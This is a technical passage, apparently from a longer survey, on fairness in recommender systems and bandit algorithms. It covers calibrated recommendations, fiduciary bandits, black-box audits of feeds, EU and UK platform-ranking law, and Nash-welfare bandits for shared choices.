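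Singh and colleagues tested their approach in a paper recommender at a 2020 data-mining conference, where half the attendees who used it got the fairer rankings. They concluded from this trial and from tests on movie ratings that a high level of fairness made rankings only slightly less useful to users. For job applicants, their reasoning seems stronger than Liu and colleagues', because an applicant who is probably the best has a stronger claim to be chosen than a group that occasionally gets lucky.

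A permanent share is better justified for songs, since B is the better choice for some listeners. But a site that could identify those listeners would do better to show B to them. Large catalogs also cause the same problem as under proportional exposure, because many weak items together get most of the showings.

### Seven romances and three action films

Calibrated recommendations reflect the proportions of a single user's past interests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance movies and 30 action movies. A calibrated list of ten would contain about seven romance movies and three action movies, but Steck showed that a recommender trained for accuracy may offer ten romance movies.

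The usual test of accuracy hides some of a user's past choices and counts how many the recommender predicts correctly. Suppose a user's choices are 70 percent romance and 30 percent action, and the recommender has only these proportions to work with. Always predicting romance is right 70 percent of the time, while predicting each genre in proportion is right only 58 percent of the time. Matching proportions lowers the success rate for the same reason as in Liu and colleagues' example.

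A recommender that also accounts for each movie's popularity can still fill the list with one genre. In MovieLens, a public collection of movie ratings, Steck found that the most popular title in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. But this user is 2.33 times as likely to watch a romance as an action film. Even the tenth romance is more likely to be watched than the most popular action film, so the recommender fills all ten places with romances.

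Counting correct guesses scores each movie separately, so it can miss what the user wants from the list as a whole. If this user wants action on three evenings out of ten, the all-romance list has nothing suitable for those evenings. A list with three action films and seven romances has something for every evening.

### Measuring and correcting the imbalance

Write p(g) for genre g's share of the user's history and q(g) for its share of the recommended list. A movie with several genres counts partly toward each. Steck measures miscalibration with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

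C(p, q) = Σ_g p(g) × ln[p(g) / q̃(g)]

q̃(g) = (1 − α) × q(g) + α × p(g)

The second line is a smoothing step, with α set to 0.01. Without it, the divergence would be infinite whenever a list left out a genre the user had watched.

For a history of 70 percent romance and 30 percent action, a list with nine romances and one action film has a divergence, before smoothing, of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The smoothed values for lists of ten are as follows.

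| Romance | Action | Divergence after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.134 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.149 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.021 |

Removing the last action film increases the divergence far more than removing the first. Steck chose this measure partly because it is so sensitive to a user's minor interests.

The recommender then looks for the list L that maximizes

(1 − λ) × s(L) − λ × C(p, q)

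where s(L) is the sum of the movies' predicted relevance scores and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on calibration. Checking every possible list would take too long, so Steck's greedy algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever movie raises this total the most.

Suppose every romance scores 0.5 and every action film 0.3. With λ at 0.5, the algorithm picks a romance, then an action film, then eight more romances. With λ at 0.9, it picks seven romances and three action films. Calibration needs a large weight because the relevance total grows with every movie added, while the divergence doesn't.

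Steck showed that the greedy list achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible value on a closely related objective. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2022), in *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations*, point out that this guarantee fails if users pay more attention to the top of the list. They proved that, for suitable measures of calibration, a greedy algorithm still achieves at least half the best possible value.

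### What calibration costs

In 2018, Steck tested the method on about 140,000 MovieLens users. In this table, recall is the share of users' hidden choices that the list contained, and lower miscalibration is better.

| λ | Recall, 10 movies | Miscalibration, 10 movies | Recall, 50 movies | Miscalibration, 50 movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
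| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

Calibrating a long list reduces accuracy only slightly, because the list has room for minor interests. In a list of ten, each action film takes the place of a film the user is more likely to watch. Yet even with ten items, a λ of 0.5 removed 60 percent of the miscalibration and lost only 5 percent of the recall. Steck suggests increasing λ further down the list, which leaves the top almost unchanged.

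Later studies don't always find that calibration reduces accuracy. Corrêa da Silva and Durão (2022), in *Introducing a Framework and a Decision Protocol to Calibrate Recommender Systems*, built 1,092 calibrated systems and reported better precision when the objective also accounted for users' rating tendencies. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in a survey also titled *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers and found that calibration generally increased diversity, led systems to recommend more of the catalog and reduced their bias toward popular items, but sometimes lowered accuracy.

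There is much less evidence about actual users. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that 88 percent of the papers they reviewed relied on recorded data, mostly about movies. Only four reported user studies. In one, 32 people rated recipes calibrated to a shopping cart slightly higher than recipes chosen for diversity, and rated both higher than recipes chosen for similarity alone. In another, with 500 people, calibration steered choices toward less famous, lower-budget movies without making the recommendations seem worse. Participants noticed that the lists were fairer only when the system told them.

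The survey includes just one field test, from 2023, in which calibration promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate. Feijer and colleagues have since reported another, at Spotify. They compared Steck's method, with targets based on each user's previous 90 days, to their contextual bandit, which learns what mix of music and podcasts to aim for at a given time and on a given device. With the bandit, the rate at which displayed podcasts led to listening rose by 36.6 percent, and total listening time rose by 1.28 percent.

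That result supports using better targets rather than abandoning calibration, since the bandit still builds its lists with Steck's objective. But the target becomes whatever mix is most likely to get the user to play something, which may not reflect the user's interests in proportion. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures only short-term engagement.

### Popular and niche tastes

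Recommendations can also be calibrated by popularity instead of genre. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, 2020) develops calibrated popularity to help both users and suppliers. The method matches the mix of popular and obscure items in a user's recommendations to the mix in their history. Someone who mostly plays little-known bands should mostly get little-known bands, and a fan of current hits should still get hits.

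The usual measure of popularity calibration sorts items into high, medium and low popularity and compares each band's share of the user's history with its share of the recommended list. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) found two faults in this measure. It can give the same score to a list that is too mainstream and one that is too obscure, and it misses differences in popularity within a band. Their replacement compares the popularity distributions of the history and the list in finer detail. They also adjust a recommender's internal calculations for each user, without retraining it, and report closer matches with no loss of recommendation quality.

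Schirmer and colleagues argue that starting with users is practical because small creators have little power to make a platform reduce its bias toward popular items, whereas platforms already care whether their users are satisfied. However, creators benefit only as a side effect, so if most listeners prefer hits, a perfectly calibrated service will still mostly play hits.

### Can past choices be trusted?

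Users can choose only from what they have been shown, so a user's history partly reflects earlier recommendations. Suppose someone watches 70 percent of the romances a site recommends and 30 percent of the action films. If a list is split equally between the genres, 70 percent of what the user watches from it will be romance. If the site calibrates each new list to what the user watched from the last one, the next three lists will be 70, 84 and 93 percent romance, although the user's taste hasn't changed.

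The site can avoid this by calibrating to the share of recommended movies that the user watches in each genre, which would keep the target at 70 to 30. It would still know nothing about genres it had never recommended. Steck concedes that calibration may keep users in a "filter bubble" and suggests mixing other genres into the target:

New target = β × p₀(g) + (1 − β) × p(g)

Here p₀ gives some weight to every genre, and β sets how much p₀ counts. With 20 equally weighted genres and a β of 0.1, about 9 percent of the romance and action fan's recommendations would come from the other 18 genres. Steck considers this addition important in practice but left it out of his experiments.

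New users pose a related problem. A user whose true interest in action movies is 30 percent has about a 3 percent chance of watching none in their first ten movies, and the observed share is typically off by about 15 percentage points. Steck's measure does not account for this uncertainty. Setting p₀ to the average user's tastes and starting with a high β would help, but would make new users' lists less personal. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach list the problem as unsolved.

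Calibration can narrow a list. If a user's history is 95 percent romance and the ordinary recommender offers 80 percent, calibration cuts the share of other genres from 20 percent to 5 percent. Studies usually report averages over all users, which can hide such cases.

It is also unclear whether calibrated lists follow users' profiles as closely as the name implies. In *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems*, Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues (2025) grouped users in three movie datasets by taste, then checked whether each user's recommendations fell into the same group as that user's history. Calibrated lists moved users between groups about as much as ordinary lists did.

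### Fairness to interests

Steck presents calibration as fairness to a user's interests, not to people. This is an unusual use of "fairness", because an interest in action films has no welfare of its own. If the list underrepresents that interest, the user is worse off, and it seems sufficient to describe this as poor service.

Calibration is closer to fairness when several people share an account, a case Steck also mentions. If one person watched the 70 romances and another the 30 action films, an all-romance list leaves the second person with nothing. Calibration corrects this, but it divides the list in proportion to how much each person watches. Someone who watched two of the hundred movies would get about one recommendation in fifty, which is hard to defend if both people pay for the subscription.

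*Calibrated Recommendations* reports that accuracy-based lists were far better calibrated for some users than for others. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) treats miscalibration as a measure of group fairness, which makes sense if the system serves one group's interests less faithfully than another's. This can happen even when average miscalibration across all users is low.

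Calibration by genre does very little for individual creators. A service could give every user exactly the right share of action films but always use the same three blockbusters. Steck left an item-centered version for later work. Such a version might test whether users watch one item twice as often as another when the system recommends it twice as often.

Other targets come from outside the user's history. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) aims to align recommendations with broader goals across the user population. A news service might use such a target to give every reader some foreign coverage, including readers who never click on it. The service would then need to justify the target by something other than the reader's past choices.

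## Duties to users and the public: fiduciary limits, audits and law

Most of the definitions so far concern how showings are divided among arms or among a user's interests. A duty limits what a platform may do to users or the public, whatever it is trying to maximize. Designers can build such limits into an algorithm, but most limits in force come from legislation, and someone has to check that platforms comply.

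### Never worse than the default

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must act in the client's interest. A bandit algorithm doesn't always do this when it explores. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020) propose a weaker duty that still allows some exploration. They compare each recommendation with the user's default, the option the user would choose without the system. For a driver using a navigation app, the default might be the usual route.

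In their model, an arm gives the same reward to every user every time, so one trial reveals it. Before that trial, the users and the system know only how likely each possible reward is. The default, arm 1, is the one with the highest expected reward at the start. Write X_i for arm i's reward, h for everything the system has observed, and p_i for the probability that it recommends arm i. The main duty, called ex-ante individual rationality, is

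Σ_i p_i × E[X_i | h] ≥ E[X_1 | h]

A stricter duty, ex-post individual rationality, requires that E[X_i | h] ≥ E[X_1 | h] for every arm that the system might recommend.

Both duties concern expected rewards, so neither promises that the user will like the result. They differ in whether the system must meet the standard before or after it draws an arm at random. Suppose that the default is worth 0.5, that a second arm has turned out to be worth 0.7, and that an untested arm has an expected reward of 0.4 but could be worth 0.9. The ex-post duty rules out the untested arm. The ex-ante duty allows a lottery that picks it with probability p, as long as

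0.4p + 0.7(1 − p) ≥ 0.5

so p can be as high as two thirds. At that limit, a user can expect 0.5 before the draw, exactly what the default would give. The user would have expected 0.7 from a system that didn't explore, so the lottery uses up the whole benefit of the service. A user who draws the untested arm also gets a recommendation that the system expects to be worse than the default. Bahar and colleagues describe their aim as never knowingly recommending something worse than the user's own choice, but only the ex-post duty achieves this for the arm actually recommended.

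They acknowledge that a full fiduciary duty would be stricter than either version. A system acting only in each user's interest would always recommend the arm that currently looks best, so it would rarely learn anything.

### Exploring within the limit

Bahar and colleagues' algorithm, Fiduciary Explore & Exploit, uses good discoveries to offset the risk of further tests.

1. Recommend the default to the first user and observe its reward.
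2. Until some arm beats the default, recommend untested arms, either alone or in lotteries between two. The expected reward must be at least the default's. If no such choice remains, recommend the default to everyone else.
3. Once an arm has beaten the default, go through the untested arms that might be better still. Recommend one outright if its expected reward is at least the default's. Otherwise, hold a lottery between it and the best arm found so far.
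4. When nothing is left to test, recommend the best arm to all remaining users.

In step 3, the system chooses the untested arm with probability (best − default) / (best − untested), where "untested" is that arm's expected reward. With the figures above, this is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, so the test takes 1.5 users on average.

The order of testing matters in step 2. In Bahar and colleagues' example, the reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30 for the default, 0 to 20 for arm 2 and 0 to 10 for arm 3, so arms 2 and 3 have expected rewards of 10 and 5. Suppose the default turns out to be worth 8. If the system tests arm 2 alone and it turns out to be worth less than 8, arm 3 can never be tested. A lottery that gives arm 2 a 60 percent chance and arm 3 a 40 percent chance has an expected reward of exactly 8. If the lottery picks arm 3 and it turns out to be worth less than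 8, the system can still test arm 2 on the next user.

The algorithm finds the best sequence by working backward from every possible ending. With K arms, H + 1 possible rewards and n users, its average reward is within a constant times KH²/n of the best that the ex-ante duty allows. The computation roughly doubles with each additional arm, so it is manageable for a handful of driving routes but not for a catalog of thousands of songs.

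The problem is harder when users can refuse recommendations, because a user who suspects a test may choose the default instead. A second version therefore divides users into blocks and randomly picks one user from each block for exploration. The others get the default until another arm beats it, and then they get the arm that looks best. If the blocks are large enough, following the recommendation is in each user's interest, because it probably isn't a test. This works only if users don't know who was picked, whereas a lawyer or trustee would normally have to disclose that kind of conflict of interest.

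### What the duty costs

The duty leaves the least room for exploration when the default is good. In the example with three arms, the default is worth more than 10 about 65 percent of the time, and then the system can't test any other arm. If the default is worth 11, arm 2 has a 43 percent chance of being better, but the system will never try it.

The loss can be severe. Suppose the default is worth 0.1, and each of ten other arms has slightly less than a 10 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. A system free to test them all would find a good one about 65 percent of the time, for a long-run average of about 0.69. Under the ex-ante duty, every user gets 0.1, because any mixture that includes an untested arm has a lower expected reward. *Fiduciary Bandits* proves that, for any K and H, there are problems on which this duty reduces the best achievable average by a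 factor of at least H(1 − e^(−K/H)), or 6.3 when both are 10. The ex-post duty can reduce the average by a further factor of at least 2.2 in problems of that size, though not necessarily in the same ones.

Typical losses may be much smaller. If every arm's reward is equally likely to take any of the possible values, and the default starts out only slightly better than the other arms, the ex-ante duty lowers the average reward by at most an eighth of the best achievable average.

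The duty protects users less when their alternatives are worse. If the default in the first example were worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, the system could send every user to the untested arm until it learned that arm's value. A dominant job site whose users have nowhere else to look would owe them very little. Bahar and colleagues also left open how to extend the duty to random rewards such as clicks, where one trial reveals little. The duty caps each user's expected loss but doesn't require the system to divide the losses from exploration evenly among users.

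The duty could also limit how far a site may go to treat items fairly. On the site with items A, B and C, showing items in proportion to their expected reward gives users an average reward of 0.65. The duty would allow this only for users who would get no more than 0.65 without the site. A user who would have found A without the site would be owed A.

### An audit for similar treatment

An outsider usually can't see how a platform chooses what to show. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) designed an audit that doesn't require this knowledge. It checks compliance with rules of the form "treat users x and x′ similarly". For instance, a regulator might require that two users who differ only in sexual orientation see similar advertisements, or that left-leaning and right-leaning users get similar medical advice about COVID-19.

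The audit treats a feed of m items as m independent draws from a probability distribution with r unknown parameters, θ, which depend on the user's data.

1. Create two hypothetical users, x and x′, who differ in the way the rule specifies.
2. Run the platform's algorithm on both and collect the two feeds.
3. Estimate the parameters behind each feed, giving θ̃ and θ̃′.
4. Report a violation if

(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²_r(1 − ε)

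The left side measures the difference between the feeds, using the Fisher information matrix to give more weight to differences that show clearly in the items. On the right, ε is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept, and χ²_r(1 − ε) is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − ε.

Suppose that each article has a political slant, negative for left and positive for right, and that slants within a feed vary around the feed's average with a known standard deviation σ. The average slant is then the only parameter. With ε at 5 percent, the platform fails if the two averages differ by at least σ√(7.68/m). For feeds of m = 50 articles and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.20, so a platform that shows one user an average slant of −0.15 and the other +0.15 fails.

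The auditor needs only black-box access to the algorithm, meaning they can submit inputs and observe the resulting feeds. The audit uses no real user's data, and it still works if the platform changes its algorithm. But the auditor also needs a numerical description of each item, and Cen and Shah warn that a badly chosen description could make the rule ineffective.

They also connect the test to people's decisions. Feeds matter because they influence what people buy, believe or vote for, but an auditor can't observe those decisions. A feed can affect decisions only through its content, so if the two feeds don't reveal any difference between x and x′, the decisions that follow from them won't either. Cen and Shah imagine the "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed as closely as possible. If even this user would form indistinguishable beliefs from the two feeds, the platform passes.

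Passing is limited evidence of compliance because ε limits false accusations, not missed violations. In the example, a true difference exactly at the limit would escape detection about half the time. Testing many pairs makes a false accusation more likely. With 100 independent pairs and an ε of 5 percent, a fully compliant platform has a 99 percent chance of failing at least one. Cen and Shah suggest allowing a set fraction of pairs to fail.

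### Can a platform comply for free?

Cen and Shah define the cost of regulation as the highest reward the platform could get from any feed, minus the highest it could get from a feed that passes the audit. They prove that this cost can be zero if the platform's reward doesn't depend on some feature of the feed, changing that feature makes the two feeds hard enough to tell apart, and the platform has enough varied content.

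In the example, that feature could be the spread of slants. If the platform's reward depends only on the average slant, the platform can keep the averages at −0.15 and +0.15 but raise σ to 1 by showing each user a wider range of articles. The limit then rises to 0.39, and the platform passes the audit without losing any reward. Cen and Shah conclude that the audit encourages but doesn't require diverse content.

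This result is theoretical, with no experiments to support it, and its main condition is doubtful. People may well click less on articles they disagree with, in which case showing a wider range would lose the platform clicks. The gap between the two averages also stays the same, and the platform passes only because 50 articles are too few to reveal it. With 500 articles, the limit would be 0.12 and the platform would fail.

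### Criticisms and other audits

Huleihel and Refael (2024) make the main criticism in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*. They argue that the most gullible user may be unrealistically gullible, which would produce too many false alarms, and that protecting this user could stop everyone else's opinions from changing gradually. They also worry that fake accounts could act even more gullible and mislead the auditor. This last point seems weak, because Cen and Shah's gullible user is a mathematical construct, not a real account the auditor picks.

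A more serious problem is that Cen and Shah's model treats the items in a feed as independent draws at one moment, so a platform could behave well during the test and revert afterward. Huleihel and Refael instead follow feeds over a set period and allow each item to depend on the one before. They compare what users saw with a reference feed chosen without regard to the platform's profits, and average the estimated influence over many users.

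Their approach depends on the platform's cooperation, because the platform has to supply both sets of feeds. Averaging can also hide serious harm to a small group, which is why Cen and Shah chose to test individual pairs. Testing pairs seems better for detecting discrimination, while an average is more useful for detecting a platform that is shifting public opinion as a whole.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) measures how much control users have over their recommendations. Reachability is how far a user can raise the chance of being recommended a particular item by rating items differently. Stability is how little other people's ratings can change that user's recommendations. A standard recommender based on patterns shared across users' ratings gave users better reachability but less stability than a neural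 network that used the order of their choices. Unlike Cen and Shah's test and audits for envy, neither measure compares one user's treatment with another's.

### Disclosure, choice and risk in EU law

The main EU law on recommender systems is the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Its definition of a recommender system covers any automated system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritize information, so it includes bandit algorithms.

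Article 27 requires online platforms, except small companies, to state in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them easily at any time. The example site could probably comply, even if B and C almost never appear, by stating that it shows whichever item users are most likely to enjoy.

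Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behavior. Two users who choose this version and differ only in their profiles should get the same recommendations, so for them the law comes close to guaranteeing what Cen and Shah's audit tests.

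However, the unprofiled version may serve some users worse. In the earlier example of a divided audience, the second half would get A instead of B. B would also lose its audience, so offering users this choice can concentrate exposure on fewer items.

Article 34 requires the same very large services to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks they create. These include risks to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights such as the right to non-discrimination. The assessment must consider how recommender systems contribute to these risks. Other articles require companies to reduce the risks they find and to pay for an independent audit every year.

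Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warned that without clear guidelines these audits could become "audit-washing", a way for platforms to legitimize what they already do. The European Commission has since adopted rules on how auditors must work. Meßmer and Degeling propose turning each broad risk into a specific scenario, such as a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed fills with content about self-harm. The auditor consults the people affected, chooses a way to measure the harm, and reports the results in enough detail for others to repeat the test. This can catch harms that Cen and Shah's audit would miss, since a platform that showed such content equally to everyone would pass a test of similar treatment.

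Article 26 of the act, which resembles Cen and Shah's first example, bans advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, including sexual orientation. The article restricts the data a platform uses, whereas the audit tests what users see, so the audit could also detect indirect targeting if the auditor changed related details such as the pages a user follows.

An older law, Regulation 2019/1150, protects businesses that sell through platforms. Marketplaces and search engines must disclose the main factors behind their rankings and whether payment affects those rankings. They must also describe any advantage they give their own products, but the regulation doesn't forbid such advantages. They don't have to reveal their algorithms or anything that would make rankings easy to manipulate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws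 cover much of the same ground.

### Equal treatment in Google's rankings

The Digital Markets Act sets stricter rules for the largest companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own products and services more favorably than similar ones from other companies, and requires them to apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" conditions to ranking.

Google had to comply with the Digital Markets Act by March 7, 2024. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search still favored the company's own services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had maintained in 2025 that its 2024 measures were enough. The penalty totaled €890 million, including a fine for restrictions on app developers, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google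 fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*. The Commission also ordered Alphabet to stop and provided for further penalties if it doesn't, so the company can't continue just by paying the fine, as it could under the payments for withheld opportunities that Ron and colleagues propose.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a similar rule on June 17, 2026. Its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results, including those in AI features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, to explain how it ranks them, and to give notice of changes. Google must also treat its own services the same as competitors', according to the CMA's explainer, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). Google must comply by December 17, 2026. Under the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*, publishers that Google has manually removed from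 its index must have a way to settle disputes.

The UK rule includes an exemption of up to six months where Google needs it to test new features on real users. This leaves room for exploration, whereas Joseph and colleagues' meritocratic rule has no such exemption.

The CMA is also considering a requirement to give people more choice of search provider. It updated its proposals for Android phones and the Chrome browser in September 2026 (CMA, 2026) and was still analyzing responses in late October. Easier switching would improve users' alternatives, so a system would owe its users more under the duty Bahar and colleagues describe.

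### How the laws compare with formal definitions

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Closest formal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Disclosure, and easy switching where options exist | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Risk assessment | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Choice | Similar treatment of users, for those who choose it |
| Regulation 2019/1150 | Disclosure | None |
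| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Equal treatment | Meritocratic fairness between groups |
| UK fair ranking requirement | Equal treatment and disclosure | Meritocratic fairness between groups |

The rules on Google's rankings come closest to a bandit definition of fairness, the milder version of meritocratic fairness that compares only candidates from different groups. If the groups are Google's services and its competitors' services, Google may rank its own service above a similar competing one only if Google's is better by the criteria that apply to both. The match isn't exact, because Article 6(5) forbids Google to favor itself but not to favor a competitor, and it doesn't define merit as expected reward or set an acceptable probability of error. If Google allowed such inputs, an auditor could adapt Cen and Shah's method by swapping the ownership labels on two services and checking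 whether the rankings change.

None of these rules guarantees anyone a share of exposure. If the example site owned none of its three items, it could show A 99.7 percent of the time and still treat all three equally in the legal sense, because it would apply the same criteria to each. The rules also don't impose Bahar and colleagues' duty, since a platform can disclose its criteria and offer a choice of feeds but still recommend items it expects to be worse than the user's default.

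EU law comes closer to setting a minimum share for on-demand video. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires on-demand services to devote at least 30 percent of their catalogs to European works and to give those works prominence. The quota applies to the catalog, not to what viewers see, and the directive sets no numerical standard for prominence. A service could therefore meet the quota with films it rarely recommends.

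## Fairness when one choice serves many people

A music app can play different songs to different listeners, but a café with one playlist or a television channel with one evening slot has to make one choice for everyone. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) studies how a bandit algorithm should choose when everyone gets the same arm but different people get different rewards from it.

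### One arm, many rewards

In their model, the algorithm picks one arm per round and then sees how much reward each of N users got from it. Write μ(i, a) for user i's expected reward from arm a, and p(a) for the probability of picking that arm. User i can then expect

U_i(p) = Σ_a p(a) × μ(i, a)

Nash social welfare, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is the product of these expectations:

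NSW(p) = U_1(p) × U_2(p) × … × U_N(p)

On this view, the fairest policy has the highest product of users' expected rewards. Suppose a café has three regulars. Two enjoy only arm 1, and the third enjoys only arm 2. Each gets a reward of 1 for music they enjoy and 0 otherwise. If the café plays arm 1 with probability p and arm 2 otherwise, the sum of expected rewards is 1 + p, the product is p²(1 − p), and the minimum is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

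| What the café maximizes | Arm 1 played | First two regulars | Third regular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Nash social welfare | 66.7% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Maximizing the sum gives the third regular nothing, which Hossain and colleagues call the tyranny of the majority. Protecting the worst-off user can instead give a small minority too much weight. If 99 regulars liked arm 1 and one liked arm 2, the café would have to split its time equally between the arms, and the average reward would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. Under Nash welfare, the regular who liked arm 2 would get 1 percent of the time. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) also aims to help the worst-off user, but in a setting where each user gets a separate arm, so users conflict less.

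Maximizing Nash welfare doesn't always produce a compromise. A small change in policy raises the product only when the winners' percentage gains add up to more than the losers' percentage losses. Take the divided audience from earlier, where A pleases everyone in one half and 60 percent of the other, while B pleases 40 and 80 percent. If a café that plays only A switches a few rounds to B, then for each switched round the first half loses 0.6 from a level of 1, or 60 percent, and the second gains 0.2 from a level of 0.6, or 33 percent. The loss is larger, so the café keeps playing only A, as it would if it maximized the sum. Maximizing the reward of the worse-off half would instead mean playing each item half the time, which gives both halves a reward of 0.7.

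These are expected rewards, so the third regular may get nothing in any single round. That evens out over a year of playlists. But Hossain and colleagues also mention a company policy that affects all employees and a conference's choice of how to organize its reviews. If a decision like that is hard to reverse, even a lottery with fair odds leaves the losers with nothing for a long time.

### Learning the compromise

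Regret is now the Nash welfare lost against the best policy p*, added up over all rounds:

R(T) = Σ_t [NSW(p*) − NSW(p_t)]

Hossain and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms. Versions of explore-first and epsilon-greedy estimate every user's reward from every arm and use the policy with the highest estimated product. Their regret grows as T^(2/3). A version of UCB, which adds a bonus to policies that use rarely tried arms, reduces this to √T, the best possible rate. But they didn't know how to find the best policy efficiently once the bonus was added.

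*An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) fixed this by moving the bonus inside the product.

1. Pick each arm once.
2. For each user and arm, take the average reward so far and add a margin for uncertainty, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Treat these optimistic figures as the truth and find the policy with the highest product. Taking logarithms makes this an easy problem for standard software.
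4. Draw an arm from that policy, record every user's reward, and return to step 2.

Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order √(NKT) + NK. For 100 users, ten arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 33,000 if we also ignore constants, compared with 316,000 for the earlier version of UCB.

Part of the proof shows that the product of users' rewards is a peculiar measure. If many users expect rewards well below 1, the product is close to zero, so the algorithm can add almost no regret in those rounds and the proof can skip them. With 100 users who can each expect at most 0.5, the product is below 10^−30, and an algorithm that learned nothing in a million rounds would have almost no regret.

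### The harder version

*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) measures welfare by the geometric mean of the N users' expected rewards, which is the Nth root of their product. When expected rewards are fixed, the same policy maximizes both the geometric mean and the product. But halving every user's reward halves the geometric mean, whereas it divides the product for 100 users by 2^100.

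Learning becomes much harder when welfare is the geometric mean of users' expected rewards instead of their product. Suppose nine users expect a reward of 1 and the tenth's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.001. The product rises from 0 to only 0.001, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.5. A tiny error in estimating the reward of someone who gets almost nothing can therefore cause a large loss of welfare. Zhang and colleagues give a UCB algorithm with regret of order K^(2/N) × T^((N−1)/N), ignoring logarithms, and prove that the exponent of T can't be improved. With two users, regret still grows as √T, but with ten it grows as T^0.9, or about 250,000 over a million rounds if we ignore constants. The best achievable regret may be much lower, because their lower bound includes a factor of 1/N³ and so rules out only regret below roughly 250 for ten users.

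If rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm can keep regret below a constant fraction of T, whether Nash welfare is defined as the product or the geometric mean of users' rewards. The obstacle is that the algorithm sees only the rewards from the arm it chose. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 to only the first of two users, and the other arm gives a reward of 1 to only the second. Nash welfare is then zero in every round, although an even lottery between the arms gives expected rewards with a geometric mean of 0.5. When the algorithm can also see the rewards the other arms would have given, Zhang and colleagues show that regret of order √(KT log T) is possible for any number of users.

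### A different person in each round

In Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, the many people arrive one after another. Each round is a new patient in a drug trial, say, and each arm is a drug. Ordinary regret depends only on the average reward, so it can be low even if the first patients served as careless tests for the rest. Nash regret compares the best arm's expected reward, μ*, with the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards:

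NR(T) = μ* − (E[μ(a_1)] × E[μ(a_2)] × … × E[μ(a_T)])^(1/T)

Here a_t is the drug the algorithm gives to patient t. If two patients can expect rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is √0.09, or 0.3. If each can expect 0.5, both means are 0.5. So an uneven trial has a lower geometric mean than an even one with the same total.

Ordinary UCB can fail this test completely. Barman and colleagues construct a trial with one drug that always works and another that almost never does. UCB gives the second drug to at least log T of the T patients, or about 14 in a trial of a million, and we can predict almost with certainty which patients will get it. Their expected rewards are so close to zero that Nash welfare for the whole trial drops to one millionth.

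The strong protection this seems to give the unlucky few depends on the drug being almost completely useless for them. If it worked for them once in a thousand times, the same 14 patients would lower the geometric mean only from 1 to 0.9999, even though they would be hardly any better off.

The remedy is to explore at random, so that every patient has some chance of getting the best drug. The Nash Confidence Bound algorithm picks arms uniformly at random for 16√(kT log T / log k) rounds, where k is the number of arms. After that it picks the arm with the highest value of

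average reward + 4√(average reward × log T / n)

where n is the number of times it has picked that arm. A refined version has a Nash regret of order √(k log T / T), which matches the best possible rate for ordinary average regret up to a logarithmic factor.

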